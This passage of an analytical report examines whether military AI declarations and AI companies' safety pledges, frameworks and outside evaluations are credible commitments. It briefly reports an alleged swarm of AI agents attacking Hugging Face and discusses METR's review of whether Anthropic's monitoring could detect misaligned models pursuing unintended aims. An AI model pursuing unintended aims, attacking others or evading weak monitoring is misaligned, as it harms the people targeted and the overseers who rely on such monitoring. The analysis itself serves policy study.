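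No inspectorate checks whether endorsers follow the declaration, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A state that ignored it would risk criticism from other endorsers if they found out. Endorsement may still affect behaviour inside a government, because officials who want more testing can point to it. But it gives a rival only weak evidence that the state will do the testing, since a state that planned to neglect testing could endorse too.

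The REAIM summits on "responsible AI in the military domain" have produced similar documents. More than 50 countries endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration at the time, and that neither the United States nor China did. RSIS (2026), the Singapore research school, noted that each earlier document had the support of at least one of the two.

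The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers. They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and Pakistan, but not Russia, India or Israel.

The refusals are hard to interpret. The document was not binding, so an insincere government could have signed it for the good publicity. A government that refuses to sign may be planning to break the principles, but it may also take its signature seriously or dislike the forum. Delegates told reporters that some countries hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies, which has little to do with weapons. China's delegation told the summit that it would deepen cooperation with all countries on governing military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, but that offer committed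 China to even less than the declaration it had declined to sign.

| Commitment | Who can change or leave it | Likely cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2018 offer | China | None until a treaty exists; then criticism, if anyone could prove that a weapon met all five criteria |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US government | Discipline or embarrassment at home |
| Political Declaration | Each endorser | Criticism from other endorsers, if they find out |
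| 2026 REAIM document | Each endorser | The same; nothing for the United States or China, which made no promise |

### Why an inspector cannot see autonomy

In all four cases, the cost depends on someone discovering the breach. A small, remotely piloted attack drone needs a camera, a radio, a processor and an explosive charge, and a drone that picks its own targets may use the same parts. The difference is in the software, which the owner can replace after an inspector leaves.

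A strike also leaves little evidence of whether a person or the weapon chose the target. If a drone continues its attack while jamming blocks every radio link, an observer can infer that no pilot was guiding it. But a person may have entered the target's coordinates before launch, in which case the drone would not be autonomous by the GGE's description.

Suppose a state that cheats keeps whatever it gains and pays a penalty only if others catch it. Cheating does not pay when

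probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty for being caught is 40, the probability of detection must be above 25% to deter cheating. If discovery also wipes out the gain, the threshold falls to 20%, because being caught then leaves the cheat 50 worse off than escaping.

| Situation | Gain | Penalty | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
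| Peace | 10 | 40 | Above 25% |
| A war looks likely | 20 | 40 | Above 50% |
| War has begun | 30 | 20 | No level is enough |

The numbers are invented, but both changes are plausible. Autonomous drones are most useful when an enemy jams the radio links that pilots depend on, so the gain rises in wartime. The penalty may fall, because a state already under attack and heavy sanctions has less left to lose. A promise that was credible in peacetime could stop being credible when fighting starts.

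*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that no outside authority can force states to obey an arms-control agreement, so they usually rely on reciprocity. If one side cheats, the other stops complying too. This threat deters a state that fears facing autonomous weapons itself, but it does little to deter one that expects to win the resulting arms race or believes its rival has been cheating all along.

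### How much an inspector would have to see

Inspections can make cheating easier to detect, but they also reveal secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, one state could arm and the other wants to stop it. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that it makes that state insecure, because the inspecting state could use what it learns to attack or to build better weapons.

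Their condition for deterring secret cheating makes the penalty more exact, since the state that cheats loses the benefits of the agreement. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, it is

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the agreement can offer as a reward. *G* is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheat, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is the chance of exposure times the reward the cheat would lose, because in the model a finished weapon soon becomes visible to everyone.

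Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 2. If a secret programme has a 20% chance of success in each period, *τ* must be at least 37.5%. If that chance rises to 30%, *τ* must be at least 71%. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring. Autonomy is a severe case, because a state that already owns thousands of remotely piloted drones might convert them by loading new software.

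Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, each side could respond to the other's cheating as soon as it began, so neither would need to trust the other. In their account, the other information that inspectors pick up is usually what prevents an agreement.

The next table adds this second requirement. The chance of detection must again be above 25%. The agreement is worth 6 to the inspecting state, so that state will exploit what it learns if it would gain more than 6 by doing so.

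| What the agreement allows | Chance of catching a cheat | What the inspecting state could gain by exploiting what it learns | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships watched by satellite | 70% | 0 | Yes |
| Drones watched by satellite | 2% | 0 | No, cheating is too easy |
| Visits to drone bases and factories | 10% | 5 | No, cheating is still too easy |
| Full access to drone software | 60% | 12 | No, the inspecting state would exploit it |

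Access to a drone's software is dangerous because the code reveals how the drone recognises its targets. An enemy could use that knowledge to disguise its vehicles or lure the drone towards decoys. The enemy might also learn how other weapons work if they share the code.

Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in three periods of arms competition, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited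 large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines two features of a technology that affect how hard arms-control promises are to verify. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access if military and civilian versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used.

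| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements were easiest | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements relied on spying or limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology: a "dead zone" for agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some of which moved between categories over time. Five fell in the dead zone, and states reached only one arms-control agreement about them, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, because any sign of its purpose is hidden in code and because armed forces and businesses will use AI for almost everything.

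The history of rockets suggests that promises to limit weapons can become easier to verify when military and civilian versions of a technology become easier to tell apart. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open launch pads. The United States could now tell them apart by satellite, so it stopped demanding inspections and signed agreements limiting missiles.

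Both theories fit what governments have done about autonomous weapons. Countries that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are legal, but each country conducts its own reviews. The Lieber Institute notes that China reveals very little about its reviews, and that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

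The Geneva talks do not cleanly test Vaynman and Volpe's argument, because the United States and Russia objected in 2026 to binding limits as such, and negotiators never got as far as disputing inspections. Vaynman and Volpe's data do not test AI directly either, because the data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons. With five cases in the dead zone, it is also hard to separate the effect of the technology from that of bad relations between the states. Their argument works best as a warning that even governments that agreed on limits would struggle to verify them.

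### Logs, test reviews and design limits

A state could reassure its rivals without opening its software by having its drones record who ordered each attack and when. It could publish a digital fingerprint of every record soon after each mission, as a developer can with its bug reports, then hand over a few records that inspectors chose at random. If 5% of missions broke the rules, inspectors who checked six random records would have a 26% chance of finding at least one breach, just above the threshold in the peacetime example.

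This works only if the records are complete and true. A cheating state could fly some drones without reporting them, or have an officer enter an approval for a target the software had already attacked. Inspectors would need another way to count missions, such as satellite images or wreckage. The records would also reveal tactics, so a state at war would probably hand them over months later or not at all.

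Governments could disclose information about test reviews while giving up less secrecy. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons its senior officials had reviewed under Directive 3000.09, how many they had rejected and why, without describing the weapons. The number of rejections would be more informative than the number of reviews, since an armed force that never rejects anything may not be reviewing weapons seriously. Foreign observers could also watch a test in which an operator stops a drone in mid-attack. The test would prove that the operator can stop the drone, but the armed force could remove the feature the next day. The GGE's draft does not go even this far. Reaching Critical Will reports that a few participants objected because the draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations instead of obligations.

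Building a human-approval requirement into a weapon works best when the limit is physical. For example, a drone could have a sealed component, which would take weeks to replace, that blocks each attack until a human operator sends a new code. An enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming its radio link, and this weakness would matter most to a government secretly planning to rely on autonomy. But inspectors would have to confirm that every drone had the component, and small drones are easy to hide.

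States could also agree to restrict things that outsiders can see, such as how close autonomous weapons are to a disputed border, the size of swarms or the weight of their explosives. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that governments manage behaviour instead of capability when a technology falls in the dead zone. They acknowledge that others can then respond only after the damage is done. With autonomous weapons, a forbidden attack may also look identical to a permitted one.

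### Four earlier promises

States have made credible promises about some weapons without solving all these problems. Four cases show which conditions helped.

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspections and, like China's 2018 offer, does not ban development. China has twice cited it as a model. The weapons were a real danger, since a Chinese company was already advertising a portable one in 1995. But cheating offered little gain, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. Even a low chance of detection could therefore deter it, and victims' burned retinas would have been evidence that the weapon had been used. Autonomy offers a much larger military gain and leaves no distinctive injury.

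The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined. They had to report their stockpiles and destroy them within four years, and together they have destroyed over 55 million mines. Destroying a stockpile is a sunk cost that a state planning to keep using mines would be reluctant to pay. Destruction also delays cheating, since the state would have to make or buy new mines first.

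The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some members on Russia's borders decided that they needed mines more than the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, and the treaty's withdrawal rules gave their rivals six months' warning. These countries had made their promises sincerely, but were willing to keep them only while they felt safe. A ban on autonomous drones would face the same pressure, and its members could reverse course faster because changing software takes less time than manufacturing millions of mines.

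The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then, in the 1970s, expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

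The Soviet leaders could expect a large gain and a low chance of exposure, so they had little to lose by signing. Many of the laboratories looked civilian, and an autonomous-weapons programme could too. The case shows that a broad and absolute promise can fail badly when nobody can check it. It also shows that large programmes depend on many people, any of whom may talk, but a small team could write targeting software, which makes a defector less likely.

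In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Over 30 other states have since made the same pledge, but Russia and China have not.

The superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe attribute those failures to the difficulty of verification, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The 2022 pledge avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict possession and rules out only one act, which everyone can see. Tracking stations in several countries would notice the debris from a breach within hours, and the United States could not deny it.

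The United States gave up little by promising not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests. It had shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite, so it had little need to repeat the test, and more debris would endanger its own satellites. The pledge is therefore believable, but it is little evidence of whether the United States would attack satellites in a war.

| Precedent | Gain from a breach | Chance of exposure | Result |
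|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Small | Fairly high if armies used them widely | No army has used them widely |
| Landmines | Moderate, and large for states that fear invasion | High for large-scale use | Most members complied; some left when threatened |
| Biological weapons | Large in Soviet eyes | Low | Massive secret violation |
| Anti-satellite tests | Small | Almost certain | A narrow but believable promise |

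A general ban on autonomous weapons most closely resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, because cheating would bring a large gain with little chance of being caught. Governments would have a better chance of being believed if they made a narrower promise, similar to the pledge on anti-satellite tests. For example, they could promise never to fly armed autonomous drones within 50 kilometres of a particular border in peacetime. Rivals could watch that area and treat any armed drone in it as a violation, without needing to know whether it was autonomous.

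### Can stigma do the work of inspectors?

Supporters of a treaty reply that a ban can work through stigma as well as inspection. A treaty can make respectable governments unwilling to own a weapon. Soldiers then hesitate to use it, companies stop making it, banks refuse to finance it and allies object to fighting beside forces that use it. This raises the penalty for cheating. It may also raise the chance of detection, because employees who think a weapon is shameful are more likely to expose it.

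Landmines are the best evidence for this view. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, yet most of its members destroyed their mines. It also influenced some countries that refused to join. In the two decades after 1997, the United States is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. American policy and a lack of wars suited to mines may explain part of that restraint. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, so the stigma did not outweigh an ally's need.

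Stigma depends on people being able to recognise a weapon and its victims. Campaigners against landmines could photograph a mine and a child who had lost a leg to one. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same wound as one flown by a pilot, and its owner can claim an officer approved the attack. Armies also increasingly depend on drones for ordinary fighting, so campaigners would have to stigmatise one way of using them while accepting others.

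The definition of an autonomous weapon matters as much for stigma as it does for inspections. If governments call a weapon "autonomous" only when it has all five characteristics in China's definition, the stigma will apply to weapons that nobody is building. A ban on drones that hunt people without a human choosing the victim would give campaigners a rule the public could understand. Investigators would still have to establish, after each killing, whether a human had chosen the victim.

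## Do AI companies' safety pledges work as signals?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, with a system card describing the risks that testers had found. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude the same month, although it already had an early version in 2022. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) compared the two decisions and treated Anthropic's delay as the stronger signal of concern for safety.

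### The system card and the delayed chatbot

Researchers welcomed GPT-4's system card as a guide to the model's risks. Imbrie and colleagues thought it did less to show that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company's other actions overshadowed it. Four months earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without publishing such detailed tests, presumably because customers were already using the model behind it. ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews.

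Anthropic gave up revenue by delaying Claude, and Imbrie and colleagues classed the loss as an installment cost because the company could not recover it later. A system card takes staff time and may embarrass the company, but OpenAI could publish one and sell GPT-4 the same day. A company that cared only about revenue would therefore have been more willing to publish a system card than to delay a release.

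However, OpenAI also delayed GPT-4, saying it had spent six months making the model safer before release. The two companies therefore differed less than a comparison of OpenAI's document with the other company's delay suggests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told a podcast that the company had feared an early release would "kick off an arms race", NDTV reported. He added that delaying the release lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But a loss is evidence of motive only if the sender expected it. In 2022 few people foresaw how popular chatbots would become, and OpenAI had planned ChatGPT as a modest "research preview", so Anthropic may have given up far more than it meant to. Few outsiders knew Claude existed, so hardly anyone could notice the signal until Anthropic described it.

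The comparison also caused trouble inside OpenAI, because Helen Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper. He thought it was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic analysis.

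Altman then spoke to board members individually about replacing Toner, according to a New Yorker article summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. When the members compared these conversations, some concluded that he had misrepresented their views. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after staff threatened to leave, and Toner gave up her seat. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 she accused him of repeated dishonesty.

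The board never explained its decision in detail, so the paper may have been a small part of the quarrel. But Altman was right that readers have more reason to believe a director who praises a competitor than to believe the company's publicity, because she puts her own position at risk.

### How companies kept their promises to governments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched for material each company had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if it showed that the company had done what it promised. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group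 settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. All 16 companies had made the same promises, so the public could not tell these companies apart by their commitments. The signing date was slightly more informative. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
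|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models passed automatically |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model. Wang and colleagues report an average score for weight security of 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The company scores they describe fit the 17% figure.

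Every company published what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology. Companies would have published some of this material without a pledge, so even a high score does not prove that the pledge changed a company's behavior.

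A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge either. A company with excellent security and no public account of it would score zero, and it might have good reason to keep quiet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the security practices they looked for.

Companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set limits on severe risks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those limits. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, names six that had not published one. It describes IBM and Samsung separately,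 because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so failing to publish one is a stronger reason to doubt a company than publishing one is to trust it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from omitting practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

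These grades measure what the companies promised in writing, not what they did. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The fine only weakly commits a company to its framework. If releasing a model a month early would bring in $50 million, even a certain fine of $1 million would not stop the release. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since they cannot violate a commitment that requires nothing specific. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is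 still legally unclear.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

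Anthropic made the most conspicuous change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models neared a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate protections. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

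Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to provide the strictest protections on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

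Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

Suppose a company would lose 10 units of value by pausing while its competitors carried on, but only 3 if they paused too. If breaking its promise to pause would lose it 6 units in trust, it would keep the promise only if the others paused. With these numbers, Anthropic's original pledge was not credible in the situation that mattered most, when competitors carried on. A promise to pause if others do is easier to believe, and Anthropic's new policy includes some commitments of that kind.

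A weakness of conditional promises is that each company may wait for the others to act first. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure their risks against one another's, they could all lower their standards together. Anthropic's argument would also suit a company that only wanted to keep selling. Anthropic conceded that no competitor had yet forced it into the situation it described.

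Even so, the original pledge had some effect. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it switched on in May 2025. It says it could meet this requirement alone at a reasonable cost. It withdrew its promise to pause before keeping that promise had become a serious burden.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but gave it credit for admitting this openly. He argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that withdrawing a promise publicly shows more integrity than quietly breaking it later. A public withdrawal at least lets employees and customers react before the dangerous model exists.

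Anthropic had always called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a living document, so outsiders were warned in 2023 that it could change. If a company has a 30% chance of revising a promise each year, the promise has about a one-in-three chance of lasting three years. The version after the one that dropped the pause took effect less than six weeks later, on 2 April 2026.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with published safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to have outside experts review the report in certain circumstances. Outsiders therefore get more information than before, but they have less basis for holding the company to account.

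### The dispute with the Pentagon

While Anthropic was loosening one commitment, it kept another and lost government business as a result. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the government's classified networks.

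The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The label threatened more than that contract, because other military suppliers might protect their own government business by no longer using Claude. A statement of principles would have cost the company almost nothing by comparison.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Anthropic would sacrifice serious money for a safety rule. If companies that would do so refuse the Pentagon 70% of the time, and other companies refuse 15% of the time, Anthropic's refusal raises the estimate to 76%. But other companies might refuse more often, to win publicity or because they expect the Pentagon to give way. If they refuse 40% of the time, the estimate rises only to 54%.

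Anthropic's later conduct could help to separate the explanations.

| Why Anthropic may have refused | What it would probably do next |
|---|---|
| It holds the limits on principle | Keep them with every customer, including when nobody is watching |
| It wanted to please staff and customers | Publicise its refusals and make exceptions quietly |
| It expected the Pentagon to give way | Soften its terms now that it knows the price |
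| It feared that its models would fail in weapons | Drop the limit on weapons once the models improve, but keep the one on surveillance |

The refusal is in tension with Anthropic's argument that year that pausing alone was pointless because less careful competitors would carry on. Anthropic refused even though it could have predicted that a competitor would take the Pentagon's business, and one did within hours. So it will sometimes accept a loss that does not change the outcome. But losing a government customer threatens the company much less than a long pause in developing its models would. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic cares about these two limits, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a model its business depended on.

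### Who pays for the promises of late 2026?

From July 2026, AI companies and their staff made several statements about slowing down. The table sorts these statements by who would bear the consequences if they were insincere.

| Move | What it offers | Who pays if it is insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | A request to the US government | Almost nobody |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Access for outside evaluators at once, then coordination with others | Anthropic pays for the access; nobody pays for the rest until others agree |
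| White House Accord, 29 September | Voluntary safety steps | A company that ignores it, but only if the president or the public objects |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI, November | Access within an agreed scope | OpenAI, if they find and publish something damaging |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Principles for a law | Nobody until a law passes |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, 30 November | Shared limits, with no number | Nobody until the companies agree on a number |
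| Kaplan's reply, 4 December | Figures on Anthropic's models | Anthropic, slightly, because competitors can use them |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement, has 1,386 signatories and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". No company committed to anything. Signing was also fairly safe, because the signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and few managers would punish staff for agreeing with such senior people.

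The statement could still be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. If each company would slow down provided the others did, like the hunters in the stag hunt, then slowing down first is less risky when it knows that senior people elsewhere share the worry. But the statement doesn't show which of the signers' employers would actually slow down first.

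In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing this whatever anyone else did. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

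The first of the three steps is by far the best evidence. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, a company that cared only about profit could support the second step almost as readily as a cautious one. He also explained that pacing means taking "adequate time" to make models safe, not halting their training, and a company can decide for itself what is adequate.

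In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A company that asks for binding rules on itself takes some risk, because legislators may impose them. But a law that slows everyone can also benefit a leading company by keeping its competitors behind it. Amodei added that Anthropic had begun to follow the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time.

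The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Amodei says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company would break no law by ignoring it. A company might still fear the president's anger, and Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon had shown that the government could make a dispute expensive. That fear would make companies keep the promise only if the administration watched for breaches and cared about them. A company that trusted its good relations with the White House could sign the accord without changing its practices.

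On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

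OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be. A limit far above today's models would not restrict OpenAI for years, while one just above them might delay its next release. Until OpenAI names a figure, a rival can't tell which it means. The promise never to surrender control is even harder to assess, because OpenAI would keep or break it only in circumstances that may never arise, and OpenAI itself would judge whether they had arisen.

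Kaplan replied four days later and offered to work with OpenAI. He said that pretraining loss is easy to fake, and objected that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The objection is reasonable, but a company that wanted no limit could raise it too. Kaplan would give stronger evidence that Anthropic would accept a limit if he proposed a better measure and a number that would slow the company's own next model.

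### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In 2023, Imbrie and colleagues suggested that companies could signal good intentions by monitoring incidents in real time and publishing internal audits. Embedded evaluators go further, because the company does not write the report. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

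| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | They publish independently |
| Company's powers | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Even so, both companies now offer something that none of the 12 frameworks contained a year earlier.

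These arrangements hurt an insincere company only if an evaluator finds the problem and the public hears of it. Suppose a published report that a company is ignoring its own safety rules would do the company 50 units of harm. If the evaluator has a 40% chance of discovering the violation and an 80% chance of publishing the finding despite the company's redactions, the expected harm is 16. If the agreed scope leaves out the team that is breaking the rules, the chance of discovery might fall to 5%, and the expected harm to 2. Readers of these agreements should therefore examine the scope as closely as the redactions. Delays also matter, because a warning published after a release cannot stop it.

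Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But examiners answer to a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot choose different examiners. METR depends on the companies' consent, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. Amodei seems to recognise the limits of a voluntary arrangement, because he wants governments to require every leading developer to accept the same arrangement.

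METR has shown that it will publish criticism. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

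METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is the best argument for outside access. Readers of the public report would have thought too well of the monitoring, and only someone who had seen the withheld examples could correct them. The criticism is also evidence that METR is candid. Suppose readers thought there was a 50% chance that METR was too dependent on Anthropic to be candid. If a candid reviewer would publish criticism this sharp 60% of the time, and a dependent one 10% of the time, the chance that METR is candid rises to 86%.

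The review was unwelcome but could have been more damaging, since METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion and nothing in the review required the company to withdraw a product. Anthropic would face a harder test if METR concluded, shortly before a planned release, that the finished model was too dangerous to release. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, as METR reasoned, then the case for calling them safe weakens with each more capable model, which makes such a test more likely.

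### Are pledges marketing, or a way to avoid regulation?

Critics of voluntary pledges often argue that companies use them to look responsible while giving up little. Wang and colleagues write that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, a critic quoted by Atlas Daily said that all the AI laboratories "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

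Critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Amodei replies that the company has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead at many points. He also defends the reputation that pledges bring, describing what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

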